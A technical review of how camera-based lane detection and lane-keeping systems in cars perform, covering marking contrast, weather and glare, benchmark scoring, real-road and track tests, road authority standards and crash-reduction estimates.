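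The software can correct for the camera's downward tilt while it detects both markings of a straight, flat lane. Parallel lines on a flat road appear to meet at the horizon in the image, so if the meeting point has moved up by nine pixels, the camera has tilted down by half a degree. A sideways error is harder to correct. If the camera points 0.2 degrees too far to the right, both markings appear shifted by 0.1 metres in the same direction at a distance of 30 metres. This is one reason workshops recalibrate the camera after replacing a windscreen.

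The camera never films the front tyres touching a lane marking. If the horizon runs across the middle of a picture 720 pixels high, the bottom row shows the road 3.6 metres ahead of the camera, and the bonnet may hide some of the road beyond that. The software has to extend the curve of the marking back to the tyres to calculate how far the tyres are from it.

These formulas assume a flat road. Hong and Li (2026) point out in *ReManNet* that ramps, undulations and banked bends systematically distort the result. If the road ahead rises 0.3 metres over 30 metres, the example camera places the marking 0.53 metres too far to the side.

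Newer networks estimate the height of the road as well as the position of the lines. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, lists such methods from 2020 onwards. One of the latest, *HSDF-Lane* (2026), reports an average sideways error of 0.19 metres up to 40 metres ahead and 0.23 metres between 40 and 100 metres. These errors are small for such distances but large compared with the 0.3 metres by which European law lets a car cross a solid line.

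### Contrast, width and retroreflectivity

A marking must look different from the road around it. Researchers often express this as Michelson contrast, which compares the brightness of the marking $L_m$ with that of the road $L_b$:

$$C = \frac{L_m - L_b}{L_m + L_b}$$

A marking as bright as the road has a contrast of 0, and one three times as bright has a contrast of 0.5.

In daylight, the contrast between lane markings and the road comes from the colour of the paint, but at night it comes mostly from the light of the car's headlamps. Road-marking crews scatter glass beads over the paint, and the beads send light back towards its source instead of in all directions. Retroreflectivity measures how much light returns, in millicandelas per square metre for each lux that reaches the marking (mcd/m²/lx). In rain, a film of water covers the beads and reflects much of the light forwards, away from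 the car. Structured markings have a raised pattern that lets water drain off, so some beads stay clear.

*Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure* (Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues, 2024) compared flat and structured markings on an Austrian test track, using a rain simulator and a glare lamp. The study measured the contrast in the camera's images and compared it with the detection probability of one open-source system.

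| Conditions | Contrast, flat | Contrast, structured | Detection probability, flat | Detection probability, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Day, dry | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Day, rain | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Dusk, rain and glare | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Night, wet road and glare | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Dry markings had far more contrast by night than by day, but the system detected them about equally well in both. On the wet stretch, where contrast was very low, detection mostly rose and fell with contrast. The researchers could not find a minimum contrast that a camera needs, probably because the software also uses edges and other features of the road. An earlier proposal set the minimum at the equivalent of 0.5 on this scale, but none of the dry daytime markings reached that level.

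Certad and colleagues want structured markings to be compulsory, and they support renewing any marking whose retroreflectivity falls below 150 mcd/m²/lx when dry or 35 when wet. Two of the four researchers work for a supplier of road-marking materials. The team's data support structured markings on wet roads at night, but not in dry daylight or in rain with glare at dusk.

Rain also reduces how far ahead a camera can see lane markings. The track had dashes 6 metres long with 12-metre gaps, and in the wet tests the second dash, more than 18 metres away, was often invisible in the pictures. At 72 km/h a car covers 18 metres in 0.9 seconds, but the lane-centring system in the earlier example steered towards a point 1.5 seconds ahead.

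The width of a lane marking matters because a distant marking covers few pixels. In the example camera, a 12-centimetre line is 12 pixels wide at 10 metres, four at 30 and two at 60. If the software halves the resolution to save computing time, the line is one pixel wide at 60 metres and its brightness starts to blend with that of the road. A 15-centimetre line is a quarter wider in pixels at every distance. Certad and colleagues tested only 12-centimetre lines, so their results do not show how much the extra width helps.

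High-contrast features other than lane markings can also mislead the software. Zhang and colleagues added shadows, reflections, tyre marks and other misleading patterns to simulated roads. On average, these cut the networks' F1 score, a common measure of detection quality, by about 10 per cent. Shadows reduced accuracy the most.

### When a marking disappears

Lane markings wear away, stop at junctions and split at motorway exits. Carmakers rarely publish how their systems respond in these cases, but there are only a few options, and one car may use several in turn.

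If only one marking remains, the software can follow it at a distance of half the last measured lane width. This works well at an exit, where the right-hand marking curves away with the slip road. A system that aimed midway between the two markings would move half a metre to the right for every metre the right-hand marking moved. Wang and colleagues recorded a Ford Mustang Mach-E that stayed in the middle of its lane where the road divided, and they suspect that it followed the unchanged left-hand marking. At a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 metres left before its lane centring switched off, although it had detected the markings clearly.

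The remembered width can be wrong. If roadworks narrow a lane from 3.5 to 3 metres and the software still places the centre 1.75 metres from the visible line, half the old width, the car runs 0.25 metres too close to the missing line. A car 1.85 metres wide would then be about 0.33 metres from that line instead of 0.58.

When both markings disappear, the system can use the road edge instead, though it is harder to detect than paint. A neural network can also estimate a likely driving path directly from the camera image. The version of Openpilot that Sato and Chen used steered along the average of such a path and the middle of the detected lane. The network can still estimate a path when there is no paint, but the driver cannot easily tell whether the car is following that path or the lane markings.

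Some lane-centring systems follow the vehicle ahead. This helps in slow, dense traffic, where other cars hide the lane markings and the car in front is usually in the lane. It is risky when that car wanders, moves round an obstacle or takes an exit.

Coasting means keeping the last lane model and updating it only from the car's own speed and rotation. At 100 km/h a 12-metre gap between dashes lasts 0.43 seconds, so coasting can easily bridge it. If the last heading was wrong by 0.2 degrees, the car drifts 0.1 metres in one second and 0.3 metres in three. A bend that begins while the system is coasting is far more serious, because a car that continues straight can reach the marking in little more than a second.

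The last option is for the system to drop out. Lane centring then hands the steering back to the driver, ideally with a clear signal. Corrective steering stays inactive, and often only the lane-detection status on the dashboard shows this. Designers choose how far the software's confidence can fall before it drops out. A strict setting interrupts the assistance often, while a lenient one lets the car steer by doubtful lines. Lane centring can reasonably steer by a substitute for the missing line for a second or two, since it has to keep steering, but a corrective system can wait until it detects a line again.

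### What benchmark scores measure

Researchers compare networks on public collections of labelled pictures. The usual measure, the F1 score, combines precision $P$, the share of reported lines that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real lines that the network finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On CULane, a collection that includes crowded roads, glare and darkness, Wang, Ding and colleagues reached 81.5 per cent in 2026, slightly more than earlier networks. The score was 94.3 per cent in normal scenes, 76.6 at night and 55.4 where the markings were missing and labellers had to infer the lanes. On TuSimple, an older and easier collection of motorway pictures, *DiffusionLane* (2025) reports 96.9 per cent accuracy, and the leading networks differ by only a few tenths of a point. On OpenLane, which also tests three-dimensional positions, *HSDF-Lane* reached 66.9 per cent.

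Benchmarks differ in what they count as a correct line. The CULane scoring program draws the true line and the reported line as bands 30 pixels wide, and requires their overlap to be at least half of the total area they cover. A reported line parallel to the true one can therefore be 10 pixels off and still pass. For the example camera, 10 pixels is at least 0.1 metres at 10 metres ahead and 0.3 metres at 30 metres. When the required overlap rises to three quarters, the best score drops from 81.5 to 65 per cent. OpenLane accepts a line if three quarters of its points lie within 1.5 metres of their true position, which is almost half the width of a lane.

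The scores also count a mistake on a line two lanes away as much as one on the line beside the car, though the nearer line matters more to a driver. Sato and Chen tested whether better scores lead to better steering by letting four networks steer a simulated car through 100 one-second clips from real drives. The F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.84, but the car's largest distance from the lane centre averaged between 0.18 and 0.21 metres for all four networks. A car has little time to drift in one second, so longer drives might show larger differences between the networks.

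Testing on single pictures gives a network the same score whether its errors are scattered or clustered in time. Suppose a network fails on 3 per cent of pictures. If the failures are scattered, smoothing hides nearly all of them. If they come together, the system has no usable lane for 108 seconds in every hour, perhaps all on one worn stretch of road.

Most networks are also tested on the same collection of pictures they were trained on. *Adapt, But Don't Forget* (Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues, 2025) took a network trained on car lanes and tested it on airport taxiways, where its F1 score fell almost to zero. Less extreme changes also matter. On TuSimple, about 2 per cent of the lines reported by CLRNet, a widely used network, are false. *DiffusionLane* reports a figure of 32 per cent when CLRNet was tested on a collection called TuLane after training on pictures from a different source.

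Even the camera's position can cause such a mismatch. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (2025) describes how to alter public pictures to match a particular vehicle's view. Two networks improved substantially after training on the altered pictures, though the test covered a single daytime route.

A carmaker could measure reliability on its own fleet, but people would have to label the correct answers in an enormous number of pictures. *LanePerf* (2025) proposes software that estimates, without labels, how well a network performs on pictures from a different source than its training pictures. The leading scores may also be a poor guide to the cars now on sale, which often use algorithms from before 2022, according to Wang and colleagues.

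## Tests of lane detection on real roads

Carmakers rarely publish how often their cameras fail to detect the lane, so outside researchers have to measure it in rented or borrowed cars. Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale for OpenLKA, an open collection of 389.1 hours of driving in 62 car models. Three drivers recorded 323 of those hours in and around Tampa, Florida, in 19 rented models. Volunteers around the world supplied the other 66 hours, which mix assisted and ordinary driving. Coverage is uneven, since the Hyundai Ioniq 5 accounts for 57 hours and 43 of the models appear only in the volunteers' recordings.

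### Measuring position from the windscreen

The Tampa team fixed a camera unit to the middle of each car's windscreen. The unit ran Openpilot in a recording mode, so the car's own lane centring did the steering. Openpilot estimated the sideways distance from the camera to each marking, counting distances to the right as positive. The average of the two gives the position of the lane centre relative to the camera:

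$$e = \frac{d_{left} + d_{right}}{2}$$

If the left marking is at −1.50 metres and the right marking is at 1.85 metres, $e$ is 0.175 metres. The lane centre is that far to the right of the camera, so the car is 0.175 metres left of centre.

This method costs far less than surveying the road with lasers, but the result depends on Openpilot. The researchers compared changes in the measured position with the car's sideways speed and found a close match. That check confirms the measured movements but can't detect a constant error. For example, a camera mounted 5 centimetres off the car's centre line would put every reading out by 5 centimetres.

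The team also used GPT-4o, an AI model that interprets images, to label the weather, the light and the state of the markings. It agreed with human labellers on more than 94 per cent of 2,000 test images. When they disagreed, GPT-4o often rated conditions as worse.

### Small errors on easy roads, large ones on hard roads

Wang and colleagues selected stretches of road that were straight or curved with a radius of more than 1,000 metres, and where Openpilot was more than 90 per cent confident of the lane markings. On these stretches the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the middle of the lane. A car 1.85 metres wide in a 3.35-metre lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side when centred, so a 0.2-metre error still leaves 0.55 metres. The result does not show how much of a normal drive meets these conditions.

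To study failures, the researchers collected clips in which the car strayed more than 0.25 metres from the middle of the lane or lane centring dropped out. They classed an error above 0.65 metres, or any dropout, as critical. Counting every dropout as critical penalises a system that stops steering as soon as the lines become doubtful, while a system that keeps steering despite the doubt and happens to stay near the middle records no failure.

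They sorted the failures by the part of the system that went wrong:

- **Perception.** On a pale road with white lines, a car strayed 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left, while a large truck was passing on the left. The driver had to take over. Openpilot also had trouble with these markings.
- **Planning.** At an exit, the right-hand marking split in two, and the car veered towards the slip road until the driver intervened. The left-hand marking still led straight on, so better planning might have kept the car in its lane, as it apparently did for the Ford Mustang Mach-E described earlier.
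- **Control.** The example is the Ioniq 5 described earlier, which ran 1.2 metres wide in a sharp bend.

The worst cases combined several problems. Wang and colleagues describe a test on a closed road in which the drivers did not intervene as the car took a sharp bend with worn lines. It crossed into the oncoming lane and seemed about to leave the road. In a sudden downpour, another car drifted more than a metre to the right before its lane centring disengaged.

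Faded markings, low contrast between markings and road, and sharp curves were the leading factors in the recorded dropouts. Poor visibility of the markings accounted for more than 60 per cent of them. Such percentages are shares of the failures, not failure rates. If the drivers spent a third of their time on roads with faded lines, a third of the failures would occur there even if fading made no difference. The Tampa team deliberately chose difficult routes, so the ranking is plausible but the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary driving.

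The same caution applies to two thresholds that the researchers derived with machine learning. The risk of straying from the lane rose markedly in bends with a radius below about 170 metres, and operation tended to become unreliable above 60.7 mph (98 km/h).

### Typical drift in bends and the 1.2-metre case

To measure drift in bends, the researchers fitted a straight line to the car's offset $d$, in metres, and the road's curvature $\kappa$:

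$$d = -8.327\,\kappa + 0.214$$

The negative slope means that cars drift slightly towards the outside of a bend, by 0.02 metres at a radius of 500 metres and 0.08 metres at 100 metres. The constant of 0.214 would put a car a fifth of a metre to one side even on a straight road, which might reflect where the cars usually travel in the lane or a bias in the measurement. The line explains about two thirds of the variation in the data.

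The fitted offset can't explain the Ioniq 5 result, because it would reach 1.2 metres only in a bend with a radius of 6 to 8 metres, depending on the bend's direction. That is close to the tightest turn a family car can make. An early version of the study puts the offset at almost 1.5 metres in a bend with a radius of 20 metres, but the slope it reports gives only about 0.4 metres.

A car probably follows most bends with a small, steady error, then runs wide quickly once the steering reaches a limit. A line fitted mostly to ordinary cases smooths out this sudden change. It describes typical drift fairly well, but a road engineer who used it to decide which bends are safe for lane centring would badly underestimate how far cars drift in the worst cases.

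### Does the dashboard show when the lane is lost?

The lane-detection status on the dashboard is a driver's main clue that the car has lost the lane. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how far drivers can rely on it. They used the difficult clips from OpenLKA, but only 16 of its 41 models broadcast the status in a form they could decode. They dropped three of these for technical reasons, including the Toyota Alphard, whose status never changed. That left 39,800 seconds of driving, about 11 hours, in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda.

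For any given second, nobody knows for certain whether the markings were readable. The researchers therefore compared the status with two other signals:

- Openpilot's confidence in the lane markings, which they counted as low below 0.5.
- The driver's steering torque, which they counted as a response if it was among that car's highest 5 per cent within the next three seconds.

### Estimating accuracy without a correct answer

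A latent-class model estimates how accurate several imperfect signals are from how often they agree. Medical researchers use it to compare diagnostic tests when no test is perfect.

Suppose that in 1,000 seconds of driving the dashboard shows a lost lane in 50 seconds and a separate camera reports one in 80, with 40 seconds in common. Assume for the moment that neither gives false alarms. The dashboard then caught 40 of the 80 truly degraded seconds that the camera reported, or half. If the two miss things independently, the dashboard also caught half of all the degraded seconds. Its 50 reports therefore imply a total of 100, including 10 that both signals missed.

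Real signals do give false alarms, so the model needs a third signal. Each second then shows one of eight patterns, depending on which signals report a problem. The model has seven unknowns: the share of degraded seconds $\pi$, and for each signal a sensitivity $Se$ (the share of degraded seconds that it reports) and a specificity $Sp$ (the share of good seconds in which it stays quiet). With O for the status, C for the camera and I for the driver's input, the pattern in which only the driver does not respond has the probability

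$$P = \pi\,Se_O\,Se_C\,(1 - Se_I) + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_O)(1-Sp_C)\,Sp_I$$

A computer looks for the seven values that best reproduce how often all eight patterns occurred. With the study's estimates, this pattern should appear in 3.6 per cent of seconds.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the signals' errors are independent. If low sun blinded both the dashboard's camera and the separate one for 60 more seconds in the example, the counts of 50, 80 and 40 would not change. The model would still estimate 100 degraded seconds, but the true total would be 160, and the dashboard would have caught 31 per cent of them instead of the estimated 50 per cent.

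### What the status missed

The model estimated that markings were degraded in 13 per cent of the seconds. During those seconds, it estimated that the dashboard showed the lane as lost only 47 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 34 to 62), while Openpilot's confidence was low 80 per cent of the time. A count without the model gives nearly the same result for the dashboard, which showed a lost lane in 1,818 (45 per cent) of the 4,054 seconds in which Openpilot's confidence was low.

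The status also raised many false alarms. In 1,000 seconds of such driving, about 130 would be degraded, and the dashboard would report 61 of them. It would also report a lost lane in about 139 of the 870 good seconds, so only about 30 per cent of its reports would be right. The share would be lower on easy roads, where markings are seldom degraded. A driver who saw this many false alarms would have good reason to stop checking the status.

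The researchers then counted episodes in which Openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds. In half of them, the status never showed a lost lane. In the other half, it usually showed one within the first second, so a status that has not changed by then will probably not change later in the episode.

| Maker | Models | Degraded seconds reported | Low-confidence episodes with no report | Seconds per hour with low confidence but no report |
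|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Lexus | 8 | 46% (20 to 67%) | 50% | 271 |
| Hyundai | 4 | 44% (33 to 63%) | 54% | 209 |
| Honda | 1 | 79% (75 to 89%) | 10% | 37 |

Honda did much better, but its figures come from one model and 74 minutes of driving. Its cars broadcast a probability rather than a yes or no, and the researchers counted anything below 0.5 as a lost lane. They used the same threshold for Openpilot, which may have made the two systems agree more often. Honda's dashboard could switch at a different value.

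The make and model of the car predicted the lane status better than the condition of the road did. Hyundai's cars showed a lost lane in about 23 per cent of seconds on faded markings and 14 per cent on clear ones. Toyota's showed the opposite pattern, with 21 per cent on faded markings and 31 per cent on clear ones.

The percentage of time that a status is on also does not show how long each outage lasts. Ten one-second outages and one ten-second outage have the same total, but a driver would notice them differently. Hyundai's typical outage lasted 5 seconds on clear markings and 14 seconds on faded ones. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 400 metres in 14 seconds. The true durations are probably longer, because 63 per cent of Hyundai's outages on faded markings were still going on when the one-minute clip ended.

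### When the status was silent and nobody was steering

Yang and colleagues call a second "silent" if the dashboard showed the lane as detected while Openpilot's confidence was low. There were 216 silent seconds per hour. In 78 per cent of them the driver was steering, mostly round sharp turns at low speed, so the missing signal mattered less. The other 22 per cent, about 48 seconds per hour, are more worrying because the driver was applying little torque and the car was presumably steering itself.

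The researchers measured the standard deviation of the car's sideways position in its lane over the next three seconds. The median was 12.2 centimetres after a silent second, compared with 4.2 centimetres when the dashboard showed the lane as detected and Openpilot was also confident. If a car drifts steadily in one direction, these values correspond to sideways movements of about 42 and 15 centimetres. The car moved more than half a metre within its lane in 46 per cent of cases after a silent second, compared with 6 per cent otherwise.

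Part of that gap arises because silent seconds occurred at lower speeds and more often in bends. After adjusting for speed, bends and car model, the researchers put the difference at 5.4 centimetres, or about 60 per cent. On straight roads alone, it was 6.4 centimetres. The comparison included only 500 silent seconds when the driver was not steering, 55 of them on motorway-type roads.

Openpilot also measured the car's position, and its readings are noisier when its confidence is low, so some of the extra movement may be measurement error. Yang and colleagues reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where readings are most reliable. This weakens the objection, but every silent second is by definition one in which Openpilot had trouble with the lane. A separate measurement, for example with precise satellite positioning, would show how much of the extra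 movement was real.

### How far to trust the 47 per cent

The clips came from difficult driving, so the study does not show how often silent seconds occur in ordinary driving. The 47 per cent figure is more likely to apply to ordinary driving, because it covers only the seconds in which the markings were degraded.

The model's degraded seconds closely follow Openpilot's confidence, so the estimate largely measures how often the dashboard disagrees with Openpilot, a newer vision system. In some of these cases, Openpilot may have been wrong or the car's own camera may have had a better view.

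The researchers also tested the assumption of independence by refitting the model with different degrees of shared error between the status and Openpilot. The estimate for the status fell to between 39 and 45 per cent. They did not run the same test for Openpilot and the driver's torque, although sharp turns affect both. Once the researchers allowed for the steering that the road itself required, drivers were no more likely to steer hard after a silent second than after other seconds. Torque is therefore a poor indicator of unreadable markings. The direct count of 45 per cent does not use torque, so it is the best evidence that the status misses about half of the moments when markings are unreadable.

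### Rain, darkness and glare

On the open road, rain, worn paint and low sun tend to come mixed together. Track tests separate them.

*Impact of improved lane marking properties* (Den Otter, 2023) describes a test at Lelystad in the Netherlands, in which three cars made 414 valid runs at 80 km/h past an old white painted line and three new markings (two tapes and a sprayed plastic). The road was dry on one day, and a watering system kept it wet on the next. A camera filmed each dashboard to record whether it showed the marking as detected.

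All the markings passed every run in complete darkness without street lights or oncoming traffic, whether the road was wet or dry. Other conditions reduced detection:

| Condition | Reported change in the likelihood of detection |
|---|---|
| Dry road instead of wet | 3.3 times higher |
| Facing the sun or oncoming headlamps | 4.5 to 5 times lower |
| Oncoming traffic on main beam at night | About 11 times lower |
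| Oncoming traffic, street lights off | 4.7 times lower |
| Oncoming traffic, street lights on | 3.4 times lower |
| New marking instead of old paint | 2.1 to 4.3 times higher |

These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds, not of percentages. If a car detected a marking in 90 per cent of runs, the odds of detection would be 9 to 1. Odds 11 times lower than that would mean detection in 45 per cent of runs, and odds 3.3 times lower would mean 73 per cent.

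Street lights helped slightly, probably because they made the oncoming headlamps less dominant in the camera image. The thesis also found that brighter daytime markings did not always improve detection, since strong light shining into the camera washes out both the road and the markings. Two marking suppliers, 3M and Triflex, provided the new products and two of the cars, so an independent repeat of the comparison with old paint would be useful. The results also depend on the status shown on the dashboard. Yang and colleagues later found that this status missed about half of the moments of poor detection in other cars, so real detection may have been worse than the videos suggest.

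*Lane departure warning system* (Lundkvist, 2012) reports measurements made on Nordic roads in 2010. In headlight, the warning system was available 98 per cent of the time on a dry road and 74 per cent on a wet one. By day, it was available 50 per cent of the time when the car was driven towards a low sun. On a sunny day, dirt on the left edge line helped reduce availability to 84 per cent.

Some lane markings are easier to detect in rain than others. In *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings*, Pike, Clear and colleagues (2019) tested lane-departure warning in continuous rain at night. Detection was related to a combination of how much headlamp light the wet marking returned and how bright the marking looked in diffuse light, including when headlamps shone towards the car.

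Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025), a German team, analysed camera images directly, without using a carmaker's software. For *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, they drove a camera car along nine 100-metre sections of motorway and scored each marking by how clearly its edges stood out. A score above 1 means that a single brightness-change threshold can detect 80 per cent of the marking's edges while rejecting 99 per cent of all other edges.

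| Marking | Day, dry | Night, dry | Night, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, flat | 6.0 | 22.5 | 1.2 |
| White, structured | 7.6 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| Yellow tape in roadworks | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

On the wet night, four of the six flat white markings scored below 1, while all eight structured markings scored above 1. This supports Certad and colleagues' case for structured markings on wet roads at night. The rain was light, though. One of the German study's four authors also works for a road-marking company. The software in modern cars uses the whole scene, so a car may still find a line that fails this test.

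False edges also changed with the conditions. A repair patch in the asphalt produced strong edges by day and none at night. On the wet night, the reflection of a traffic sign produced false edges that were absent on the dry road. An inspection done only on a dry afternoon will miss some of the features that cause false edges and may find others that matter only by day.

### Worn lines and missing lines

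The same car may behave differently from one run to the next on the same road. *Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems* (2025) reports tests of three cars on two slightly curved stretches of Lithuanian road with worn or missing lines. Each car drove a stretch three or four times at up to 80 km/h, on a wet surface with snow at the roadside. In one or two of every four runs, the system lost the lane and the driver had to correct suddenly. Isolated failures also occurred on the same road when it was dry and clean.

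On a straight road with good lines, all three cars reacted in time, even to drifts of 0.6 to 1.0 metres per second, which are faster than any in the European approval test. A buyer who tries the system on such a road will therefore learn little about how it behaves in a bend with worn paint. Unpredictable failure may be worse than regular failure, because three good runs encourage a driver to relax.

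In one test, a car that could not hold the lane warned the driver by light, sound and vibration and braked briefly before the dangerous stretch. Drivers need such a response, and the test shows that a system can sometimes detect its own limits in time.

The researchers also simulated a gap in the markings at 60 km/h, a speed at which a car covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds. The simulated car crossed a gap of 19.5 metres safely but left the lane after one of 20.7 metres in a nearly identical bend. By the end of the longer gap, it was pointing so far off course that its camera no longer detected the line. The 20-metre limit is specific to that simulation.

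Warning a driver is less demanding than steering, and warnings worked well on good rural markings. For *Automated Vehicles and the Readiness of Western Australian roads*, Mackenzie, Dutschke and colleagues (2018) drove two cars across centre lines, edge lines and unmarked road edges in Western Australia. The cars warned correctly in 154 of 189 crossings (81 per cent), with rates of 95 per cent at centre lines, 90 per cent at marked edges and 39 per cent at unmarked edges.

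The average understates how well the systems detect lane markings. Of the 35 missed warnings, 25 happened where there was no line, and 13 of these were also below the carmaker's minimum speed. Excluding those 25 crossings, the cars warned in about 93 per cent of cases. Five further failures involved lines that were dull in poor light or hard for the field team to see, and one remained unexplained. Sites that the researchers added because they expected errors there also lowered the average. At the planned sites, errors occurred at only 4 of 110 crossings.

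### What motoring organisations found

AAA, the American motoring organisation, tests complete cars as sold to customers. In its 2020 tests of cars that steer and control their speed, most problems involved keeping the car in its lane (Fortune, 2020). AAA said little had changed since it tested four other vehicles in 2018, and urged carmakers to stop adding the technology to more models until it worked more consistently.

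In a later AAA test with simulated rain, cars with lane-keeping assistance switched on left their lane in 69 per cent of runs, according to AAA's *Rained Out*. MotorBiscuit's *AAA Says Rain Hampers Driving Assistance Tech* puts the figure in ideal conditions at 37 per cent, so rain accounts for a little under half of the wet-weather failures. A windscreen dirty with bugs and grime made little difference.

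RK Motors' *Driver-assistance technology can fail in rain, leading to crashes in AAA study* reports that, to simulate rain, a nozzle sprayed water over the windscreen while the road stayed dry. The test therefore covered blurred images but not wet lane markings or glare from a wet road. AAA noted that wet roads could make the results worse.

The 37 per cent is not directly comparable with the result for the Tampa cars, which stayed within 0.2 metres of the middle in good conditions. AAA counted the share of runs in which a car crossed a marking, while Wang and colleagues selected nearly straight stretches on which Openpilot detected the lines confidently. A car can hold the middle for almost an entire run and still cross a marking at one difficult point.

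IIHS engineers also tested five lane-centring systems on open roads, concentrating on curves and hills because both challenge the systems. Just before the top of a hill, the camera cannot see the road beyond it, so the software has fewer markings to show where the lane goes.

### Roadworks and false lines

Roadworks often leave two sets of lines on the road. In Germany, for example, temporary yellow lines override the permanent white ones, which usually stay visible underneath or beside them. The camera has to distinguish the two colours, and the software has to give the yellow lines priority.

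The measurements by Biermeier and colleagues suggest why this is hard. The yellow tape scored about as well as white markings by day, but only about a twentieth as high on the dry night. On the wet night, all four yellow markings scored below 1. The team also had to analyse the yellow tape by its colour, because a greyscale image loses the colour difference. Software that relies mainly on brightness would tend to favour the old white line at night, when drivers find the layout hardest to follow.

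If yellow lines move the lane 3 metres to the left over 100 metres and a car keeps following the old white lines at 80 km/h, it moves towards the right-hand yellow line at 0.67 metres per second. In a temporary lane 3 metres wide, the tyres of a 1.85-metre-wide car reach that line after 0.9 seconds. If the driver instead follows the yellow lines and crosses a solid white one without indicating, the system may treat this as a drift and apply corrective steering towards the closed part of the road.

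Ordinary maintenance can also create a second set of lines. Mackenzie and colleagues use the term "pseudo lines" for scratches, gouges, leftover markings or repair patches that run along the road in a thin strip. One of their sites had false edge lines of this kind. They recommend that road authorities avoid making pseudo lines and remove existing ones.

### What road authorities have changed

Most of the test reports end with recommendations for road authorities. Mackenzie and colleagues want more rural roads to have edge lines, centre lines and sealed shoulders, because a warning given as the tyre crosses the line is useful only if there is room to recover. Den Otter recommends testing new markings on wet roads against oncoming headlamps, since good results in easy conditions are a poor guide to performance in hard ones. Reddy, Farah and Huang, in *Operational Design Domain Requirements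 for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, also argue that road authorities should do more to prepare for automated vehicles.

A 2019 amendment to the European Union's law on road infrastructure safety requires member states to pay specific attention to whether driver-assistance systems, as well as people, can detect markings and signs. The amendment itself sets no minimum contrast or retroreflectivity.

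The December 2023 edition of the American manual on signs and markings is more specific. For authorities that want to help vehicle cameras, it recommends making lines on major roads at least 6 inches (15 centimetres) wide, continuing a dotted edge line past exits and adding contrasting markings on pale road surfaces. The last two measures address the kind of failure that Wang and colleagues later recorded at an exit and on a pale road. These recommendations are guidance, so an authority can comply with the manual without following them.

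Authorities usually decide when to repaint lane markings by measuring how visible they are to people, which can be a poor guide to how well cameras detect them. Biermeier and colleagues found that retroreflectivity was a good predictor of how clearly white markings stood out in camera images at night, but the usual measure of daytime visibility did not predict contrast in daytime images. The lowest daytime measurement was 124 mcd/m²/lx, above the German renewal threshold of 104, so the study can't show whether cameras begin to fail near that threshold. The researchers want new minimum standards that take account of weather and light, because a marking that a camera detects easily on a dry night may be almost invisible to it in the rain.

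## Effect on crashes

Lane assistance could help in as many as 23 per cent of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). That figure covers crashes of a relevant type, and the systems prevent only some of them. To estimate how many, researchers compare the crash records of cars with and without lane assistance.

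### Comparing crash records

Crashes per car is a misleading measure of the effect of lane assistance, because cars that have it are newer, often have other safety equipment and may have more careful owners. Researchers also rarely know how far each car has travelled.

When mileage data are missing, researchers can use a method called quasi-induced exposure, which counts two kinds of crash. Relevant crashes are those that lane assistance might prevent, usually a car running off the road with no other vehicle involved, and control crashes are those it should not affect, usually a car being hit from behind. Cars that are driven more are hit from behind more often, so the number of control crashes stands in for distance travelled.

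*Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (Scharber, 2024), a report for NHTSA, illustrates the method with round numbers.

| | Cars with corrective steering | Cars without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ran off the road | 150 | 2,000 |
| Hit from behind (control) | 100 | 1,000 |

Cars with corrective steering had 1.5 road departures for every control crash, and the others had 2. The estimated reduction is

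$$E = 1 - \frac{150/100}{2000/1000} = 0.25$$

or 25 per cent.

In PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), cars with warning and corrective steering had 31,408 road departures and 202,283 control crashes, while cars with no lane assistance had 133,761 and 586,899. The ratio of road departures to control crashes was therefore 32 per cent lower with warning and corrective steering than with no lane assistance, and it was 40 per cent lower for cars that also had lane centring. After PARTS allowed for other differences, the reductions were only 5 and 4 per cent.

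Most of the raw gap therefore came from differences other than lane assistance. PARTS removed that part with a regression that adjusted for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit, vehicle type, model year and other factors.

The effect of model year is the hardest of these to separate from that of lane assistance, because few new cars from 2020 onward lacked the systems. PARTS measured how crash patterns improved from one model year to the next among 2015 to 2019 cars without lane assistance, and assumed that the trend continued. For example, if each model year had 3 per cent fewer road departures per control crash than the one before, a 2022 car would have about 9 per cent fewer than a 2019 car, even if neither had lane assistance. If 2022 cars with the systems had 13 per cent fewer than 2019 cars without them, PARTS would attribute only about a 5 per cent reduction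 to the systems. If the underlying trend has slowed since 2019, this method understates the benefit.

When effects are this small, the choice of control crash matters a great deal. If cars with lane assistance were hit from behind 5 per cent more often per kilometre for some unrelated reason, a system that did nothing would appear to prevent 4.8 per cent of road departures. The two kinds of crash also tend to happen in different places, with two-lane roads accounting for 63 per cent of single-vehicle road departures but only 31 per cent of control crashes. PARTS says a separate comparison using the mileage of individual vehicles supports its choice of control, which is somewhat reassuring.

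### Warning, corrective steering and lane centring compared

For its November 2025 study, PARTS linked the equipment records of 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 American states. It counted only single-vehicle road departures, because police reports on two-car collisions do not show which car left its lane. The table gives the estimated reductions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

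| Equipment | All road departures | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and corrective steering | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
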